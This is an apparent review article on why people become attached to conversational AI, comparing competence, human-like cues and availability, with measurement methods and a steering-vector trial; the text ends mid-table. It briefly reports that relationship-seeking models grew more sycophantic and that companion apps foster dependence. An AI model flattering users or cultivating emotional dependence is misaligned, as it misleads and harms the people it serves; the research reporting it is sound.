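# What drives human attachment to conversational AI: competence, human-like cues or availability

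## What attachment to an AI system means, and the three proposed causes

Attachment to conversational AI is a person's lasting emotional bond with a machine that can converse or keep company, such as a chatbot, voice assistant, robot or game character. People have confided in chatbots since the first one appeared in the 1960s. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults chosen to match the census. A third of them had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most (68%) had used a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot built for many tasks, such as ChatGPT. Only 5% had used a companion app, built for an ongoing emotional relationship, such as Replika or Character.AI.

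Why people become attached is less clear. Three causes have been proposed: the system is competent, it seems human, or it is always available. The cause matters to anyone who builds or regulates these products. If people become attached because the system seems human, a developer can make it seem less human without making it less helpful, but weakening an attachment based on competence means making the product worse.

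### Four markers of attachment

The term comes from the psychiatrist John Bowlby, who wanted to explain why infants cling to a caregiver. Bowlby described something like a thermostat. The child keeps track of whether a protective figure is within reach. When danger, tiredness, pain or separation pushes the child's sense of security below a set level, the child seeks the figure out, and once security returns, the child goes back to exploring. Later researchers applied the idea to adult partners, pets and even objects. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, applies it to companion apps, using four markers:

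- Closeness: the person wants to stay near the figure or in touch with it. Some Replika users kept the app open while they worked.
- Safe haven: the person turns to the figure for comfort when distressed, as a user does who opens the chat after a row at home.
- Secure base: the person draws enough confidence from the figure to go and do things elsewhere. A user who walks into a job interview calmer because the companion will be there afterwards would be an example.
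- Separation distress: the person feels sadness or longing when contact ends. Some users mourned when an update changed their companion's character.

The evidence is weakest for the secure base, as De Freitas concedes. Teenagers report practising social situations with AI companions, but this need not involve any feeling of security.

Mary Ainsworth, who developed attachment theory with Bowlby, distinguished attachments from other affectional bonds. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) takes this distinction from her work. An affectional bond is lasting, emotionally important and directed at a particular figure whom no other can replace. The person also wants contact with that figure and is distressed by involuntary separation. Someone can have such a bond with an old friend they would never call in a crisis. The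 bond is an attachment only if the person also looks to the figure for security and comfort and uses it as a secure base. Researchers dispute whether any tie to a machine meets these criteria.

### Liking, habit, one-sided ties and dependence

Several everyday states resemble attachment, and studies often measure one of these but report it as attachment. Khan and Blagrove complain that robot researchers have used "attachment" to mean liking a machine, trusting it or continuing to use it.

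Liking is the easiest to confuse with attachment, but someone may enjoy a witty chatbot and forget it as soon as a wittier one comes out. The two can also move in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues had people talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks and varied how strongly it sought a relationship by joking, simulating emotion, disclosing things about itself and showing personal interest in the user. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the cold and formal ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. A developer who tracked only satisfaction scores would have missed this rise, though most of it came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access,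 and sadness is only one of the four markers.

Habit is repeated use without emotional investment. Someone who asks a kitchen speaker for the weather every morning out of habit checks the forecast another way when the speaker breaks. Researchers cannot distinguish habit from attachment by usage logs alone. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance, or a central role in managing one's emotions.

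Psychologists call a one-sided bond parasocial, such as that of a viewer who grieves when a favourite soap opera character dies. The term fits chatbots awkwardly because, unlike the character, they answer the user. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, still use it, treating attachment to AI as a special kind of parasocial attachment that involves direct interaction. They call the bond non-reciprocal because the user receives support and owes none in return. De Freitas calls AI companions reciprocal, but means only that their replies depend on what the user does, so the two descriptions are compatible.

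Emotional dependence is feeling unable to find comfort or manage one's mood without the system. Someone who cannot get to sleep until a chatbot has offered reassurance is dependent. Dependence is narrower than attachment and more often harmful, and either can occur without the other. The person who needs reassurance to sleep can be indifferent to which chatbot provides it, and someone who is fond of one particular companion can miss it during an outage and still cope well.

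### Competence, human-like cues and availability

For the three explanations to compete, each has to name something that a developer could change while leaving the other two alone.

Task competence is how well the system answers questions and gets things done. A developer could change it alone by switching to a weaker or stronger model while keeping the same name, voice and hours of availability. The argument that competence causes attachment starts from the idea that people become attached to figures who can meet their needs. Shu and colleagues propose a three-stage process that begins with competence. The user expects the system to be useful, then develops feelings about it, then forms a stable picture of it as a source of support. They cite longitudinal work in which people had difficulty bonding with robots that had no practical use. Their hypothesis is about the order of these stages,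 and it leaves open whether more competence produces more attachment once a system is useful enough to keep.

Human-like cues are features that suggest a person, such as a name, a voice, a body, claimed feelings or a life story. A developer could remove them without changing the content of any answer. Kirk and colleagues came close to doing this when they compared relationship-seeking versions of an AI with cold ones. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful, but those versions raised every measure of attachment in the study. They also combined several cues with signs of interest in the user, so the study can't show which of these raised attachment.

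Availability is how easily and how often a person can reach the system, including whether it contacts the user first. A daily time limit, closing hours or an end to notifications would change availability without changing the conversation itself. Continuity, meaning whether the system remembers the user and keeps the same character, should be tested separately because a system can be open at all hours and remember nothing. Attachment theory gives strong reason to expect availability to matter, since the attachment system Bowlby likened to a thermostat monitors whether the figure is accessible. But Khan and Blagrove point to an early longitudinal study in which infants did not reliably choose the person who did most of their routine care, so time spent together did not determine whom they preferred.

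Five kinds of system combine the three in different strengths. The entries below are rough and describe typical products.

| Kind of system | Task competence | Human-like cues | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app (Replika, Character.AI) | Moderate; built for conversation more than for tasks | Strong: name, persona, claimed feelings, often a face | Strong; on the phone at any hour, and may send the first message |
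| General-purpose assistant (ChatGPT, Claude) | Strong | Moderate: fluent first-person language, usually no life story | Strong |
| Voice assistant (Alexa, Siri) | Narrow in older versions; wider in those with a modern language model | Moderate: a voice and a name | Strong at home, though it mostly waits for a command |
| Social robot (the robot dog Aibo) | Weak for most tasks | Strong, human or animal: body, gaze, movement | Constant presence, but in one place |
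| Game character | Weak outside the game | Strong: face, voice, written history and emotions | Only while the game runs, and a fixed script runs out |

The top two rows are becoming harder to tell apart. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour on a ten-point scale, and the average score rose by almost a point a year.

Perceived responsiveness, the user's sense that the system understands, validates and cares about them, overlaps with more than one proposed cause. Researchers also call it feeling heard. Picking out what upset the user requires a grasp of language and context, which looks like competence. But understanding and caring are things that people do, so a system that seems to do them also seems more human. Availability may also contribute, since *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) links constant access to a sense of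 reliability, and personalised answers to a feeling of being known. Responsiveness belongs next to competence because the system has to do something well before anyone feels heard. It still needs a separate measure from task competence, because a chatbot can have either without the other, for example when it fixes a spreadsheet without making the user feel understood.

### Why people treat machines socially

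Most claims about human-like cues rest on two theories. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed the older one, "computers are social actors", in the 1990s. They held that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so even faint social signals from a machine trigger the responses people have to one another. On this view, the reaction is automatic and occurs even when people know they are dealing with a machine.

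Their best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught students 20 facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the tutor on the same machine gave it 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.5 from those who used an identical machine in another room. People tend to show the same politeness to each other, rating someone's work more kindly when that person is the one asking. The computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer". Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups gave 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that the effect holds only while a technology is new. Alternatively, participants today may assume that networked computers share what they type, and so have been polite to both machines. The original result may also be partly due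 to its small sample, with only ten students in each group.

People write to language models more bluntly than to other people, according to research reviewed in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Yet users also describe the models as responsive and attuned, and treat them as social partners while knowing what they are. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) summarises a revision of the theory that allows for this, in which people may, with experience, build separate habits for dealing with machines instead of applying the ones they use with each other. Courtesy towards a computer tutor is still a long way from attachment, and while the theory explains why a social response can start so easily, it does little to explain why one lasts.

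The other theory concerns anthropomorphism, which is the user's attribution of human qualities to a thing, as distinct from the cues that designers control. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a robot that backs away when someone approaches. One observer concludes that it is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. A third, who knows how such robots work, may attribute no human qualities to it.

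In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three factors that determine how strongly a person attributes human traits to something nonhuman. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit, which a voice or a face can influence. The second is the wish to understand and predict, which leads people to explain a system's puzzling behaviour in terms of moods and intentions. The third is the desire for company, which leads people who lack social contact to find it in things. A developer sets the cues and has some influence over predictability, but users already differ in their need for company, so the same chatbot can be a tool to one customer and a friend to another.

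Reeves and Nass thought of anthropomorphism as a conscious belief that takes effort to maintain, and of the effect they described as unconscious and effortless. Reminding users that they are talking to software might therefore weaken anthropomorphic beliefs, but it should do little to prevent an automatic response.

### ELIZA

The first chatbot had almost none of the abilities of its successors. Joseph Weizenbaum built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and explained in full how it works in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, splits the sentence around it and puts some of the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it recognises only "you" and "me", and can print "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it prints something neutral such as "Please go on", or returns to an earlier remark it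 has stored. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

ELIZA's best-known script imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' words back to them. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist asks about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum wrote that speakers make this assumption themselves, and that it helps them keep a "sense of being heard and understood".

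Some people who used ELIZA were hard to convince that no human was typing, while others knew it was a program. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, describes a secretary who had watched him work on the program for a long time. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that many users grew emotionally attached during brief sessions, and that the sense of intimacy persisted after Weizenbaum explained how the program worked.

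ELIZA had human-like cues but little competence or availability. It could do no task, and people could reach it only through an electric typewriter connected to a shared mainframe. But it used language, spoke in the first person and played a psychiatrist, a role in which saying little can pass for insight. It is therefore good evidence that people can feel understood by a program with almost no competence. The evidence of attachment is weak because it consists of anecdotes about short conversations, and confiding in a program for an afternoon shows neither a lasting bond nor distress at losing it. The setting also contributed to the effect, since Weizenbaum told newcomers to imagine that they were talking to a psychiatrist and to stay in the part, and the replies quickly got worse when they didn't.

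He also thought users would excuse odd replies for as long as they could reconcile them with their picture of the program as a listener. Once they had made too many excuses, they could abandon that picture entirely. On this account, competence still matters, but later, by sparing users the need to make excuses. Gu and colleagues draw a similar contrast between generations of chatbot. Early chatbots had enough social features for people to see something human in them but too few to sustain a relationship, whereas language models can follow a long conversation and, in some products, resume it the next day.

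## Measuring attachment and separating its causes

Nobody measured how attached people were to ELIZA or compared it with another program. A sound study needs a measure that distinguishes attachment from liking and habit, and a comparison between people whose systems differ only in one proposed cause. Many published studies lack one of these. The most common result, that people become attached to systems they see as human, comes mainly from surveys, and several features of those surveys make that result more likely.

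### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure attachment by questionnaire. Cheng and Yu (2026, *Ergonomics*) developed a 15-item AI Attachment Scale. They grouped the items using answers from 531 people and checked the grouping on a second sample of 375. The items formed three dimensions: emotional support, separation distress and secure base. Emotional support roughly corresponds to the safe haven, so the scale covers three of the four markers of attachment but has no separate dimension for the fourth, closeness.

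There is a second AI Attachment Scale, also with 15 items. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2025) developed it in *Attachment to artificial intelligence*, using five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. Its dimensions are emotional closeness, social substitution (using AI in place of people) and normative regard (roughly, how much moral consideration the person thinks the AI deserves). It does not include separation distress or secure base. Someone who prefers chatting with an AI to meeting friends, but would not be upset if it disappeared, could score high on this scale and low on Cheng and Yu's. Readers comparing results "on the AI Attachment Scale" therefore need to check which scale each study used.

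Other questionnaires measure different things. The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, which Waseda University announced in 2025, measures a person's attachment-related tendencies toward AI, which can exist without a bond to any particular system. In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) tested a five-item scale on 5,855 people. It measures only emotional dependence and deliberately leaves out task use and time spent. A developer mainly worried about harm may learn more from this scale than from either attachment scale.

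Questionnaires are limited by what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which the chat logs of 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The students may not have recognised what they were doing, or the researchers may have counted ordinary friendliness as companionship. People can also sound more attached than they are. Khan and Blagrove note that owners name their robot vacuum cleaners and assign them genders, so affectionate language alone is poor evidence of a bond. They add that repeatedly asking people about a relationship can strengthen it, because describing their feelings may make people more committed to them.

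A questionnaire may also record people's attitude to a type of product when the researcher wants to know about their attachment to one system. Khan and Blagrove compare this to asking people how they feel about cats in general to find out how they feel about their own cat. Mitchell and Jeon, in *Exploring Emotional Connections*, reviewed 30 studies of attachment to robots. All 30 relied on subjective measures, and 16 lasted less than a day, which is too short for a lasting bond to form.

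### Tests of behaviour and withdrawal

Biologists test bonding in animals by letting an animal choose between a familiar partner and a stranger, and timing how long it spends beside each. Khan and Blagrove suggest a similar behavioural test of people's attachment to robots and other artificial agents. The user can choose between their own agent and another of the same kind, and the researcher logs the time spent with each. The two agents must be equally capable and look alike, or the test will measure a preference for competence or appearance rather than attachment.

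Researchers can separate an artificial agent from its history, which they can't do with an animal. Khan and Blagrove propose offering users a choice between the original agent with its history, the original with its history erased, a copy with the history, and a copy without it. A user who insists on the original, even when the copy has the same history, is attached to that particular agent. This choice is meaningful for a robot with a body, but a chatbot user could not tell the original from a copy with the same memory and character unless told. For chatbots, it is more useful to compare the same model with and without its memory of the user, which tests the effect of continuity.

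A preference test can't show that the agent provides comfort or security. People may stay with a familiar chatbot simply because they don't want to explain their job and family all over again. Khan and Blagrove therefore add two further tests:

- For the secure base, participants work on a puzzle that has no solution. Their own agent is absent, present but silent, or present and encouraging, and in a fourth condition an unfamiliar agent sits there silently. If the agent is a secure base, people persist longer when it is there, even when it says nothing, and the unfamiliar agent makes no such difference.
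- For the safe haven, the researcher introduces a mild threat and watches whether the person turns to the agent. A slower pulse is not enough, because a person can be calmed by something they did not seek out.

The puzzle test needs little more than a camera and several sessions, and Khan and Blagrove consider the security tests the easiest part of their programme to carry out. Even so, none of the studies they examined included a complete security test. In the study that came closest, children touched a home robot more during a staged separation, but they had no second robot to turn to.

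In withdrawal tests, researchers take the agent away and measure users' distress. In the mildest version, the agent stays present but stops responding for less than a minute. Kirk and colleagues used another mild measure based on how participants parted from the agent at the end. Researchers can also schedule an interruption of several days, or wait for an outage or an update. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality.

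The main difficulty is that people also get annoyed when a product breaks, so distress at an unresponsive agent may not show attachment. A researcher could separate longing from irritation by interrupting an equally useful product, such as a search tool, for a comparison group. Unplanned interruptions also make it hard to say how common distress is. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on changed and lost companions, lists studies that include interviews with 25 Replika users and an analysis of a Replika forum, where people who felt nothing when their companion changed had little reason to post about it.

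Withdrawal tests are also the measure most likely to harm participants. The risk is greater in the more scientifically valuable studies, because they last long enough for participants to become attached to the agent and mind losing it. Khan and Blagrove point out that participants who consent on the first day, before any bond exists, have not agreed to lose something they care about. They want researchers to ask for consent again before the interruption, and they oppose staged separations altogether for children, care-home residents and others who are easily harmed.

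### Whether anyone has shown attachment to AI

Khan and Blagrove turn these tests into a procedure for classifying the tie between one person and one artificial agent. It asks four questions:

1. Is there a tie at all? It must outlast the novelty, matter to the person, lead them to seek contact, and cause distress when something actually interrupts it.
2. Does the person prefer this agent to a matched alternative?
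3. Does the agent alter the person's bodily or emotional state, for example by damping a stress response?
4. Does the person seek it out under threat and use it as a base for exploring?

The procedure classifies a tie as an attachment if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 are yes, and as an affective social bond if the answers to 1, 2 and 3 are yes. Partial evidence leads to one of four lesser verdicts: an affiliative preference (questions 1 and 2), an affectional tie (question 1 alone), non-specific regulation (question 3 alone), or no relationship to classify. The procedure records "not tested" separately from "not met", so a study that never looked for a secure base doesn't count as evidence against one.

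When Khan and Blagrove applied this to a sample of published studies, none met the criteria for an attachment or an affective social bond. They classed seven as "no relationship to classify", including one that had measured a bond with a single question after two robot speeches of under three minutes each. De Freitas and colleagues' study of companion apps counted as evidence of an affectional tie because it recorded distress at real shutdowns and updates, but it offered users no alternative companion, so it could not show affiliative preference. Only research on owners of the robot dog Aibo showed that. When Sony stopped supporting the old models, some owners paid another firm to keep their own dog running rather than switch to a newer one.

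A second review, by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, came to a similar conclusion. They examined 12 studies of robots, scripted chatbots and language models from 2010 to 2025, and found meaningful connections but no proof of true attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). In one of the studies, 90% of the students who used Replika felt moderate to high social support from it, but this doesn't show that they sought it out in distress or drew confidence from it in other parts of their lives.

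The review's original search records were lost, so the reviewers had to go back and verify each source, and they do not present the 12 studies as a complete set. The lack of proof in these studies also doesn't show that attachment is absent. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this review alone, because Khan and Blagrove sampled the literature separately and found the same gap.

De Freitas argues that AI companions already meet all four markers. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, his evidence includes a study of 14 Replika users who made the app part of their bedtime or lunch routine. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

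The two sides apply different standards of proof. De Freitas counts a marker of attachment as met when some study finds it in some users. Khan and Blagrove want the markers together in one person, directed at one agent, with a comparison that rules out other explanations. That is stricter than the standard psychologists usually apply to adults, since they often measure attachment to a partner by questionnaire alone. Still, attachment is defined by the combination of closeness, comfort and distress, and separate studies of each can't show that they occur in the same people. On present evidence, some markers clearly occur in users of companion apps, but nobody has demonstrated the full combination.

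The evidence for addiction is similarly incomplete. Impram and colleagues call use problematic only when people lose control, neglect other priorities, or carry on despite harm. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports that researchers found all six components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse, across 318 online posts by teenagers. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. These findings are good reasons to take the harm seriously, but both have limits. Finding all six components across many posts is weaker evidence than finding them in one person, and the Replika users came from social media groups for companion chatbots, where strong feelings are likely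 to be over-represented.

A developer can make progress without settling this dispute. It makes sense to measure dependence and each marker separately, and to report the results under those names. A change that reduces distress at separation without reducing comfort could be good, but a single attachment score would hide it.

### Why surveys tend to favour human-likeness

In *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*, Lan, Liu and Chen (2026) surveyed 538 students in Fujian, China, about the conversational AI they used for studying. The students rated on five-point scales how human-like, warm and responsive the AI seemed, and how attached they felt to it. Human-likeness was the strongest predictor of attachment (β = 0.507), followed by warmth (β = 0.322) and responsiveness (β = 0.132). If two students rated warmth and responsiveness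 equally but one rated human-likeness a standard deviation higher, the model predicts that this student would score about half a standard deviation higher on attachment. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Lan and colleagues concluded that human-like cues drive emotional bonding more than functional performance does.

The "responsiveness" scale here measured speed, efficiency and help with tasks, which are closer to task competence than to feeling heard. The warmth scale, which covered care and emotional support, is a closer measure of feeling heard.

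The coefficients also exaggerate the differences between the three predictors. Anthropomorphism on its own correlated with attachment at 0.79, warmth at 0.73 and responsiveness at 0.66. The predictors also correlated with one another, at between 0.62 and 0.68, and each coefficient reflects only what the other two predictors can't explain. If quick, useful answers help make an assistant seem caring, some of the effect of competence would be counted in the coefficient for warmth.

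Another difficulty is shared-method bias, which arises when the same people report both the supposed cause and the supposed effect in the same way. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and a good mood can raise every rating. If these influences account for a fifth of the variation in each of two scales, the scales will correlate at 0.2 even if they measure unrelated things. If the true correlation is 0.3, the observed correlation will be 0.44 (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2).

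Lan and colleagues checked for overlap among their measures using the variance inflation factor, and treated any value below 3.3 as acceptable. At 3.3, the other measures already account for about 70% of the variation in the one being tested (1 − 1/3.3), so passing the check rules out only very large overlaps.

Shared-method bias can inflate every correlation in a survey, but the correlation between anthropomorphism and attachment is inflated further because the questions about them are similar. In a study described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, users rated their emotional bond with an AI and statements such as "I think AI is alive". Someone who has grown fond of a chatbot will probably find that statement easier to accept. Lan and colleagues estimated how strongly their scales would correlate without random error. The estimate for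 attachment and anthropomorphism was 0.864, where 1 would mean that the scales were indistinguishable. That is below their chosen limit of 0.90 but above the stricter limit of 0.85 that some researchers use. The estimate for attachment and responsiveness was 0.731.

The influence may also run the other way, from attachment to anthropomorphism. A user who has come to rely on a chatbot for comfort may start to credit it with feelings, and a survey taken at one moment would find the same correlation. Surveying people twice does not always settle the order. *Behaviour authors emotion* reanalysed data from 234 students in Singapore who had completed Kasturiratna and Hartanto's scale on two occasions. It originally concluded that reliance comes first, because using AI in place of people predicted later emotional closeness, while closeness did not predict later use. The author published a correction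 in August 2026. The two surveys were only a week apart, and the coefficient fell from 0.249 to 0.127 in a model that allowed for measurement error. Chance could explain the lower figure, so the data do not establish either order.

Surveys are also limited because they can detect a cause only if it varies among respondents, which matters most for availability. Students at the same universities use similar assistants, which are about equally capable and available at all hours, but the students differ a good deal in how human they think an assistant is. Lan and colleagues did not measure availability separately. If they had, it might not have predicted attachment, even if none of the students would have become attached to an assistant available for only an hour a week.

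Cheng and Yu also found that anthropomorphism was the strongest predictor of attachment. Their result adds only limited support, because the two surveys may share the same biases. Neither survey tested a human-like cue, so developers cannot infer from a high coefficient for anthropomorphism how much attachment would fall if they removed the product's name or its claims to have feelings.

### Measures that contain their own cause

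Some studies include human-likeness in the outcome they measure. Yao, Tian and Kim (2026), in *Loneliness to consumption intention*, surveyed 393 adults in China who used companion apps at least twice a week. They defined the "emotional bond with the AI" as a combination of anthropomorphism, emotional responsiveness and parasocial intimacy. They wanted to explain why lonely users are willing to pay for extra features, and the definition causes no problem for that purpose. But using the same measure to test whether anthropomorphism causes the bond would be circular.

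If a bond score is the sum of three equally variable, uncorrelated parts, one of which is anthropomorphism, each part will still correlate with the total at 1/√3, or about 0.58. A researcher could then report that anthropomorphism is strongly related to bonding when the correlation exists only because the bond score includes anthropomorphism.

Definitions can have the same flaw. *What is Digital Attachment?* lists perceived agency and reciprocal responsiveness among the four dimensions of the bond it proposes. Mitchell and Jeon define attachment to a robot as an emotional bond that arises through prolonged interaction, a unique robot identity and effective communication. Their definition includes versions of all three proposed causes. By contrast, the four markers describe only how the person behaves and feels, so they do not assume a cause.

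### What random assignment fixes and what it leaves

A randomised experiment deals with most of the problems above because chance decides who gets which version of a system. Attachment can't influence which version a person receives, which rules out reverse causation. If the groups are large, lonely people and people who agree with everything will be spread about evenly between them. Participants who guess the purpose of the study may still adjust their answers, which is one reason to include a behavioural test.

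Comparing two versions of a chatbot does not show which part of a version made the difference. Suppose one group's chatbot is instructed to "be warm and show that you care about the user", and the other group's is instructed to be neutral. The warm one will probably write longer answers, ask follow-up questions and return to things the user said earlier. Users may find it kinder, but they may also think it is cleverer and has a better memory. If attachment rises, any of these could be the reason.

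Researchers can help keep the content of warm and plain answers the same by having one model write every answer and a second rewrite it in one style or the other. People who don't know which version they are reading can then rate the answers for accuracy. Participants should also rate how capable, human-like and attentive the system seemed. These ratings can show whether changing the tone also changed how capable the system seemed, but they can't remove that effect.

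Comparing only people who talked to the system for equally long can give a misleading estimate of how a version affects attachment, because people often talk for longer to a version they enjoy. Suppose one group uses a warm version and another uses a cold one, and half of each group is lonely. Lonely people end the study with an attachment score of 60 and everyone else with 40, whichever version they used. Both groups average 50, so the version has no effect. But suppose only the lonely people talk for long to the cold version, while everyone talks for long to the warm one. Those who talked for long then average 60 in the cold group and 50 in the warm group. A researcher who compared only these people would wrongly conclude that warmth reduces attachment by 10 points.

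Statistical adjustment for time spent can go wrong in the same way. It can also remove part of a real effect, because warmth may build attachment partly by leading people to talk more. The main result should therefore compare everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to the other, however long they talked. Developers need this comparison too, because their customers will also choose how long to talk. Researchers should also follow up participants who drop out, because if people who dislike the cold version leave early, those who stay will be unusually fond of it.

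A randomised trial protects against self-selection only for the feature it assigns. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of a chatbot for 28 days, but they chose how much to use it beyond what the study required. Comparing heavy and light users in such a trial therefore has the same weaknesses as a survey.

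### An experiment that crosses the three causes

To test availability, a researcher has to assign it as well. The most economical way to study all three causes is a factorial experiment, which varies each of them independently. In this illustrative design, each participant gets a chatbot with one option from each row:

| Proposed cause | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Task competence | A stronger model | A weaker model |
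| Human-like cues | A name, a life story and claimed feelings | None of these |
| Availability | Open at any hour | Open for one hour each evening |

Testing two options for each of the three causes requires eight groups. The chatbot has the same memory in every group, so that continuity does not vary. The study should run for at least two months, since interest in a new robot or chatbot often fades after a few weeks. At the end, participants complete an attachment scale, and those who consent again can take part in a short interruption of access to the chatbot.

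The design uses participants efficiently because each one counts in every comparison. To estimate the effect of human-like cues, the researcher compares the four groups that had them with the four that didn't. The stronger model and the longer hours were each given to half the groups on both sides, so those differences cancel out. The researcher then regroups the same participants by model to estimate the effect of competence, and by hours to estimate the effect of availability.

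To work out how many people this takes, suppose the researcher wants to detect a small effect of 0.15 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. With N people in all, each side of the comparison has N/2. If scores are measured in standard deviations, the variance of each side's average is 2/N, and the variance of the difference between the two averages is 2/N + 2/N = 4/N. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is the square root of this variance, 2/√N.

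By the usual convention, a result counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of reaching that line, the true effect must be a further 0.84 standard errors away, which makes 2.80. So 0.15 must equal 2.80 × 2/√N, which gives:

N = 4 × 2.80² / 0.15² = 31.36 / 0.0225 ≈ 1,400

The combined experiment needs 1,400 people, with 175 in each of the eight groups. Three separate experiments, one for each cause, would need about 4,200. If a fifth of the participants are likely to drop out, the researcher should recruit 1,750 for the combined experiment.

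Interactions are much more expensive. An interaction means that the effect of one cause depends on another. Human-like cues might, for instance, build attachment only when the model is good enough to keep up the impression. To test this, the researcher works out the effect of the cues with the stronger model, works it out again with the weaker one, and subtracts. Four averages now enter the calculation, each from N/4 people and each with a variance of 4/N. The total variance is 16/N, so the standard error is 4/√N, twice what it was. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, 0.075 standard deviations, then:

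N = 16 × 2.80² / 0.075² = 125.44 / 0.005625 ≈ 22,300

This is sixteen times as many people, because doubling the standard error multiplies the required sample by four and halving the effect multiplies it by four again. With only 1,400 participants, the experiment would have about an 11% chance of detecting such an interaction. A study of that size that reports that the causes "do not interact" has ruled out only large interactions, of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more. A university would struggle to recruit 22,300 people for two months, but a company with millions of users could do it.

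Even with a large enough sample, the three effects aren't directly comparable, because each depends on how big a change the researcher made. If the human-like version has a name, a face, a voice and a backstory, while the stronger model is only slightly better than the weaker one, human-like cues will probably seem to matter more than competence. The fairest comparison is between versions the developer would consider releasing, such as this year's model and last year's, or the present persona and a plainer one.

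## Human-like conversation

Experiments can test whether human-like cues cause attachment, which surveys can't establish. Kirk and colleagues ran two trials in the UK in spring 2025. In the main trial, 2,028 people had weekday conversations of five to ten minutes with a model for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned how strongly each person's model sought a relationship, whether the conversations were about personal wellbeing or UK policy, and whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations. Because everyone in the main trial had the same underlying model on the same schedule, the trial tests human-like cues and continuity but can't rank them against task competence or availability.

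### Setting the strength of relationship-seeking

Researchers usually change a chatbot's manner with a written instruction such as "be warm". Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal activity instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length that corresponds to some trait. If h is an activation and v is the vector, the model carries on its calculation with

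h + λv

where λ (lambda) sets the strength. A positive λ makes the model show more of the trait, a negative λ makes it show less, and at zero the model behaves as usual. The trials used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

To find the vector v, the team assembled about 16,000 examples, each with two possible replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. The team then trained v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets anyone download and modify. It is far less capable than current assistants.

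A steering vector is also harder for users to override than a written instruction. The team simulated users who asked the model, midway through a conversation, to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. The steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models following written instructions shifted by about four points. If a month-long trial used written instructions, some participants assigned to a cold model could make it friendly just by asking, which would undo their random assignment.

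The vector had little effect on the model's competence. At the strengths used in the trials, scores on most of 12 standard tests, including tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's. One exception was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which rose steadily with the vector's strength, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though participants encountered a slightly narrower range of strengths. The warmer models therefore also agreed with people more, and some of the attachment they produced may be a response to agreement.

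The warm versions combined jokes, simulated emotion, self-disclosure, interest in the user, sycophancy and claims of personal experience. The trials varied all of these together.

### Effects on attachment

The main comparison is between the warm versions (0.5 and 1) and the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). The table gives the difference for each outcome, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points |
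|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| How likeable the AI was | +5.44 |
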